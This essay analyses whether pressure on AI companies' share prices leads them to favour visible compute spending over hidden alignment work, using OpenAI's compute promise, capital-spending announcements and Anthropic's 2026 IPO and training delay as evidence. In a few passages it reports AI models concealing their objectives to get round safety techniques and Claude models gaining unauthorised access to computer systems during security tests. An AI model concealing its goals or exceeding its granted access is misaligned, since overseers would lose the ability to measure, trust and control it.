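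Safety headcounts depend on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer who spends a third of the week fixing a model's tendency to deceive users may have an ordinary engineering title, while someone on a safety team may mostly write reports. Headcounts also leave out compute, and some experiments require a large cluster no matter how many researchers a company has. If AI systems do more of the work, the number of people will become an even poorer guide to how much safety work a company does.

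Another approach is to count publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety. The safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, and seemed to be rising slightly at DeepMind. This surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

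The result may reflect publishing habits more than research. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke also counted every item equally, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. Anthropic's safety share could have fallen simply because its other teams had begun to publish more.

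A more serious problem is that companies keep much of their best capability research secret. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, of which ten are about safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the others, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it published only six of the others, safety's share of publications would rise to 57% without any increase in safety work.

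Outsiders can also see a company's published safety research, but not its internal alignment work. A paper can attract recruits and reassure customers or regulators, so a company has reasons to publish it that don't apply to tedious checks on an unreleased model. A manager who cares about appearances might even move alignment researchers from internal work to papers. Anyone who judged the company by its papers would then think its safety effort was growing, even though its internal work had shrunk.

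Readers also can't easily tell what a safety paper is worth. One commenter on Finke's post thought that none of the companies was doing any safety work that could prevent AI from killing everyone. Many researchers at those companies would disagree, so people can see the same work and still differ on how productive it is.

At three machine-learning conferences, 8.3% of the papers so far in 2026 have been about safety. This figure covers the whole field. It can't show how any one company divides its staff or compute, because many authors work at universities and companies choose which of their results to submit.

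### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Outsiders normally can't see how much an AI company spends on alignment, but in July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about it. The company set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the following four years.

The promise applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, that share would be only 2%.

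Outsiders also had no way to check whether the team was getting its compute. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and that the team never received close to 20%.

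The manager in the first example of hidden spending has the same problem and can't credibly promise to spend the efficient amount, because outsiders can't see whether the company keeps the promise. Investors and the public learned about the shortfall only because people who had seen it told others about it.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to use the compute elsewhere, for instance if customer demand grew faster than expected. The episode doesn't show that investors caused the shortfall. OpenAI was not publicly traded, and its managers might have made the same decision if they had cared only about the company's eventual value.

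### Do investors reward spending on compute?

The signalling theory predicts overspending on compute only if investors treat higher spending as good news. Large technology companies offer a rough test, because they often announce capital spending plans with their quarterly results. The following table gives some large and small reactions.

| Company and date of announcement | Planned capital spending | Share price on the next trading day |
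|---|---|---|
| Meta, July 30, 2025 | $66–72 billion in 2025, with the lower end raised by $2 billion | +11% |
| Meta, October 29, 2025 | $70–72 billion in 2025, with a notably larger increase to come in 2026 | −11% |
| Alphabet, October 29, 2025 | $91–93 billion in 2025, up from an earlier plan of $85 billion | +2.5% |
| Amazon, October 30, 2025 | About $125 billion in 2025 | +10% |
| Meta, January 28, 2026 | $115–135 billion in 2026 | +10% |
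| Alphabet, February 4, 2026 | $175–185 billion in 2026 | −0.5% |
| Amazon, February 5, 2026 | About $200 billion in 2026 | −6% |

Investors do not consistently reward higher spending. Meta's shares fell by a tenth when the company warned of a huge spending increase, then rose by as much three months later when it announced the increase for 2026. Microsoft's shares fell 10% on January 29, 2026, the day after it reported that its quarterly capital spending had grown by two thirds.

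These reactions are harder to interpret than the ones McConnell and Muscarella studied, because the companies announced their spending plans alongside sales and profits, while McConnell and Muscarella could exclude announcements that came with other news. Meta's forecast of strong revenue probably explains much of its rise in January 2026, and Microsoft's cloud business had just slowed slightly. In October 2025 Meta also reported a tax charge of almost $16 billion. But its revenue had grown by 26%, so weak sales can't explain the fall, and concern about spending probably contributed a lot.

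One possible explanation is that investors like compute spending when they can see demand for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, so investors can tell fairly soon from cloud growth whether customers want the new capacity. Meta uses most of its compute itself, so investors have to judge the spending by advertising revenue. But Amazon's shares still fell in February, when its planned spending increase was very large.

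Brailsford and Yeoh found a somewhat similar pattern in Australian announcements, where higher investment was good news at companies with strong growth prospects and bad news at those without. If investors expect extra compute to be wasted, a manager who cares about today's share price has a reason to buy less of it. The signalling premium on compute may therefore be positive at one company and negative at another, or change sign at the same company within a few months.

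None of this evidence comes from the shares of a company whose main business is developing AI models. Anthropic went public only in November 2026, so its shares have little history to study. Shares of Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, rose 3% on the day of Anthropic's October prospectus, and Forlini attributes the rise to what the prospectus revealed about the two companies' deal. The rise suggests investors expected Broadcom to profit from Anthropic's spending, but it doesn't show whether they thought the spending was good for Anthropic.

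Lenders have been willing to support Anthropic's plans. When the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt tied to the programme, much of it arranged before revenue surged in 2026. But about $35 billion of that debt was for chips, and Broadcom had agreed to support much of the chip financing, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stopped paying. So the lenders were relying partly on Broadcom's finances, not only on their own judgement of how productive Anthropic's compute would be.

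## Whether compute spending crowds out alignment work

Compute is mostly visible spending and internal alignment work is mostly hidden, so an AI company could make both of the mistakes that the theory describes. For a short horizon to make compute spending crowd out alignment work, four conditions matter:

1. The company's leaders care about its near-term valuation.
2. Visible spending on AI capability raises that valuation by more than the spending is really worth.
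3. Outsiders can't easily verify alignment work.
4. Capability and alignment work compete for the same people or compute.

If a company's leaders care about its valuation and outsiders can't verify its alignment work, the company will spend too little on alignment even if it buys the right amount of compute. Compute spending reduces alignment work further only if capability spending also earns an excessive reward and capability and alignment work share a resource.

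### Founder control and the stock market

Anthropic's leaders have had a public share price to worry about since November 2026, but the voting terms in the prospectus protect them from shareholders who dislike their decisions. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company.

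A hostile bidder who bought all the other voting shares would have only 49.9% of the general vote and still couldn't choose most of the directors, so the takeover threat Stein describes is close to zero. The directors are also legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

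Founders who keep control can still have other reasons to care about today's price. The Class F share carries votes but no right to profits, so the founders profit through their ordinary shares, which they may want to sell. The prospectus cover sets their votes at 50.1% but does not state how many ordinary shares they must keep. A founder could therefore have a high w because he plans to sell a large stake, without giving up control.

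Some existing shareholders planned to sell in the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was also considering longer-than-usual lockups, the periods after a listing when insiders can't sell. Longer lockups would lower w for anyone who had to wait.

Anthropic may also need to raise more money. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand, and the offering raised another $81 billion. Even if all of that went to the company, it would have $212 billion, but roughly $450 billion of its compute and other commitments fall due before the end of 2030. Revenue may cover the difference. If it doesn't, Anthropic will have to borrow or sell shares, and a low share price would make that more expensive.

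Leaders who can ignore the share price won't necessarily spend more on alignment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure with the one that gives Mark Zuckerberg control of Meta. Meta went ahead with higher capital spending for 2026 even though its shares had fallen sharply at the first warning of the increase. Michael Jensen's old worry about managers who care too little about the share price applies here, because a founder with secure control is also free to overspend on compute.

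Anthropic's leaders therefore probably have a w above zero, but lower than it would be if others could buy the company. The difference could matter, because in the first example of hidden spending, lowering w by 0.1 raises that spending by a tenth of the first-best amount.

### Whether investors overvalue capability spending

Share prices at the large technology companies have sometimes risen and sometimes fallen on news of higher compute spending, so investors may not always reward it. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central plan is to have its models help build better models, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. An investor who believes this will probably welcome heavy spending on capability.

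But a rise in the share price would not be enough to establish the second condition, because good investments should raise the price anyway. Suppose Anthropic signs a compute contract that costs $10 billion and brings in $12 billion, both in today's money, and its market value rises by $5 billion. The contract accounts for $2 billion of the rise. The other $3 billion comes from investors thinking better of the company's prospects in general.

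If w is 0.5, that $3 billion is worth $1.5 billion to the managers, so they would sign a similar contract even if it lost $1 billion. Outsiders see only the $5 billion rise. To work out how much of it is a signalling premium, they would need a good estimate of what the contract will earn. Nobody has published one for contracts that run for decades, so this condition remains the least certain of the four.

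### Checking alignment work from outside

The case for the third condition is stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a figure. As with OpenAI's promise of 20%, outsiders can check the statement against little besides headcounts and published papers, which are poor measures of internal work.

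Even Anthropic may find it hard to tell how well its alignment work is going. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It also said the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

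If managers can't tell whether alignment work has succeeded, giving them a longer horizon won't be enough. A manager who cared only about eventual value might still spend too little, or spend plenty on methods that don't work. This problem differs from the one in Stein's model, where the manager knows what a hidden cut will cost.

Alignment failures do sometimes become public. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models' alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

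Such incidents give investors some early information about the results of alignment work, which should increase hidden spending, according to the model of Dessaint and colleagues. If incidents predicted 10% of the variation in the work's eventual value, hidden spending at w = 0.5 would rise from 50% to 55% of the first best. The true effect may be smaller because incidents depend partly on luck, and a company that tests its models thoroughly will find more of them than one that doesn't look.

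Outside evaluators could learn much more by working inside the company. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

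Evaluators with similar access could count the people and compute that a company devotes to alignment and publish the totals. Investors would then know the amount, though the company would still be tempted to relabel routine work as alignment.

### Shared people and compute

Engineers who know how to train large models can often work on alignment too, so the time they spend on training leaves less for alignment. The two kinds of work can also draw on the same supply of compute, as they did at OpenAI, whose leaders reportedly refused requests for compute from the team working on controlling future systems.

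But capability spending can also help alignment research. A researcher studying how a very capable model might hide its objectives needs a model that can hide them. Now that models do some of the research, a better model may also make each alignment experiment cheaper. In the λ example, this would lower λ, perhaps below zero.

Alignment work can make products better. A company that uses an AI system to write software doesn't want it to damage other systems in order to finish a task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If so, some alignment work pays for itself fairly soon.

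Capability and alignment work probably compete more in the short run than in the long run. In any given month, a company has a fixed number of chips and trained engineers. Over several years it can buy more chips and hire more people, and successful capability work brings in the money to do so.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and gives 5% of them, or 5,000, to alignment. It then doubles its total to 200,000 and cuts alignment's share to 3%, or 6,000. The share has fallen by two fifths, but alignment researchers have 20% more compute than before. To show crowding out, a critic would have to argue that alignment would have received more than 6,000 chips if the company had spent less on capability.

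Even so, 6,000 chips might not be enough. More capable models could need much more alignment work, so the work could fall further behind even if it grew every year. Amodei made a similar argument in September, when he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer sufficient and that companies had to slow down so that prevention could keep up.

The effect also depends on the kind of alignment work. Making this year's model more reliable helps sell it, so investors will eventually see some of the benefit in revenue. Research on controlling far more capable systems may earn nothing until those systems exist. Heavy spending on capability could therefore increase alignment work on current products while drawing people away from long-range research, and a single total for all alignment work would not show this shift.

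### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and to better secure its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

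*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running models for users). The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

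On the same day, Anthropic also announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It said it would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Investors did not punish any of this. The shares opened about 7% higher and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%.

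The transfers show that a company can move people from capability work to safety work when its leaders want to. They also support the fourth condition, because if Anthropic can fill alignment and security jobs from its model-building teams, the two kinds of work must share staff. The rise in the share price counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which investors dislike anything that slows a company down.

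It doesn't count against the theory of hidden spending, because Anthropic announced these transfers. Investors may reward alignment work they hear about and still give the company no credit for work it never announces.

The case also doesn't test the signalling theory well, because Anthropic delayed using compute without saying it would buy less. Its contracts still ran for years. The delay may even have helped short-term profits. Anthropic had been buying expensive compute at short notice, and chips that weren't training the next model could have served customers or run other research.

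Shareholders also had selfish reasons to like some of the news, since model weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets and better security protects the business. The announcement did not say how many of the transferred employees would work on alignment and how many on security.

A single day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had just listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives the offer price as $83, and the outlet also reported the shares opening 34% higher, at about $111. By the last close before the essay, little more than a week later, they had fallen 17% to $91.88. A 15.9% rise is large, but these shares were already moving a lot.

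Rumours may also have moved the price. Nolan reports that word had spread over the weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed it, and some experts thought some of the claims were probably overblown or based on wrong information. But investors who believed the rumours may have bought shares because they now thought the company's models were more capable, in which case the rise would reflect capability rather than caution.

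Investors may also have known about the delay already. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26 that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus when the delay happened or which model it affected.

It is unclear whether this was the delay that Amodei announced in November. Both involved pretraining and the security of weights, and six weeks is more than a month. But the October prospectus described a delay that had already happened, while the one in the essay ran from November to January. Part of the November news was five weeks old if the two were the same delay. Otherwise, investors already knew that Anthropic was willing to delay training for security, so a second delay should have surprised them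 less.

The timing also matters because a company about to sell $81 billion of shares has more reason to worry about its share price than one that has just sold them. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but Anthropic announced its own delay within five weeks. Investors' reaction in late November therefore can't show what Anthropic's leaders would have done if they had expected news of a delay to spoil the offering.

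### Whether a safety step can be a cheap signal

Safety measures can be visible too. If investors, recruits or regulators think better of a company that delays a model, managers may delay one so that they can announce the delay. Outsiders can infer that a company is careful from a delay only if careless companies wouldn't do the same.

Suppose a delay costs any developer $3 billion in lost profit. A careful company uses the time to prevent accidents that would have cost its owners $2 billion, while a careless one does nothing useful with it. The careful company's owners still lose $1 billion, so its managers will delay only if announcing the delay raises the company's market value enough. The table shows the rise required.

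| Weight on today's price (w) | Careful company delays if the rise exceeds | Careless company delays if the rise exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 0.9 | $3.1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 1 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

When w is 0.5, a rise of $5 billion would lead only the careful company to delay, so investors could tell which company was careful. A rise of $10 billion would lead both to delay, and investors would learn nothing. As w approaches 1, the range of increases that would lead only the careful company to delay disappears, because managers no longer care whether the time is well spent. Zhu's model has the same problem when every firm pays the same cost.

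Anthropic's share price rose by $14.57 on November 30, adding about $14 billion to the value of the shares it had just sold to the public alone. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is less than $8 billion, and the company kept selling its existing models during the delay. If investors reliably paid that much for such an announcement, a careless company would want to make one too. It might hesitate if it expected to lose a lasting lead, or if the rumours had caused the rise.

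The two main estimates of how much the delay matters are far apart. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median at only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

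Both could be right, since Anthropic did not stop its other research. The next model might reach customers six weeks late while the research behind later models hardly slows. The delay would then hurt the business without giving the world much more time. But if research continues at almost full speed, the company's lead may not shrink much either, and the delay would be a signal that required little sacrifice. The forecast also covers only timing, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

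The 14-day waiting period attracted less attention than the training delay but could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period while AI was speeding up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic has adopted the waiting period only as an experiment, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the company had kept a new model out of capability research for all 14 days.

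Outsiders can't easily check the training delay either, because they don't know when pretraining would otherwise have begun. One LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was a natural gap between training runs presented as a sacrifice. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. A third thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for so small a gain.

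Transferring more than 100 people is harder to fake than a delay, because those people know where they work. The sacrifice is also more obvious, since Anthropic loses their work on new models. But outsiders know only that the transfers are happening, not what the employees will do in their new teams or whether the company will quietly move them back next year.

Recruiting can distort these signals in a similar way. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they will fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then copy the practices that sound best in interviews, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

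### Other reasons to buy so much compute

Companies may spend heavily on compute to impress investors, or they may have other, good reasons to do so. Each explanation implies something different about alignment work.

| Explanation | When compute spending rises | What happens to alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Before leaders sell shares or raise money | Unannounced work falls if it shares staff or compute |
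| Customer demand | When customers want more than the company can supply | It falls during shortages and recovers when new capacity arrives |
| Competition | When rivals are close | It falls when rivals are close and recovers if all of them slow down |
| Real returns | When better models earn more than they cost | It rises where it improves products or research |

Customer demand explains some of the spending. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that if new data centres arrive late, Anthropic has to limit customers' usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. A company in that position might take chips from alignment researchers even if its managers ignored the share price. But demand can't explain all of the spending, because Anthropic has spent more compute on research than on running models for users.

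The commercial returns to research may also be high enough to justify its compute costs. An interviewer on Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* asked Amodei whether Anthropic was spending too little on compute, given how soon he expected very powerful AI. If it was, a manager who didn't care about the current share price would buy even more. Alignment work could still suffer from a temporary shortage of engineers, but the cause would be a good investment rather than extra spending to impress investors.

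Even a company with a long horizon could spend the amount on alignment that is best for its owners and still spend far too little for society. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Shareholders would bear only part of that loss, because they can lose only what they invested.

Competition is the explanation that best fits the events of November. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and in his second essay he asked for a law requiring every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. A company that fears losing its lead would behave this way even if its shares had never traded.

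Rivals' setbacks may also have made the delay easier. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, suggested that Chinese developers had started to fall behind and that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic shifted towards safety when it could do so without losing much ground, as the competitive explanation predicts. However, Anthropic has not given this as its reason.

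Anthropic's share sales could provide a better test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the company's November 10 amendment lists the earliest dates when holders may sell more of their restricted shares. Researchers could use these dates much as Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used vesting dates, to identify when managers had more reason to care about the share price.

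If signalling matters, Anthropic should announce more compute contracts shortly before those dates, while the staff and compute for unannounced alignment work shrink. If demand or competition explains the spending, these changes should instead follow capacity shortages or rivals' new models. Anyone can collect the contract dates, but only people with access to internal records, such as the company's embedded evaluators, could see what happened to the alignment work.
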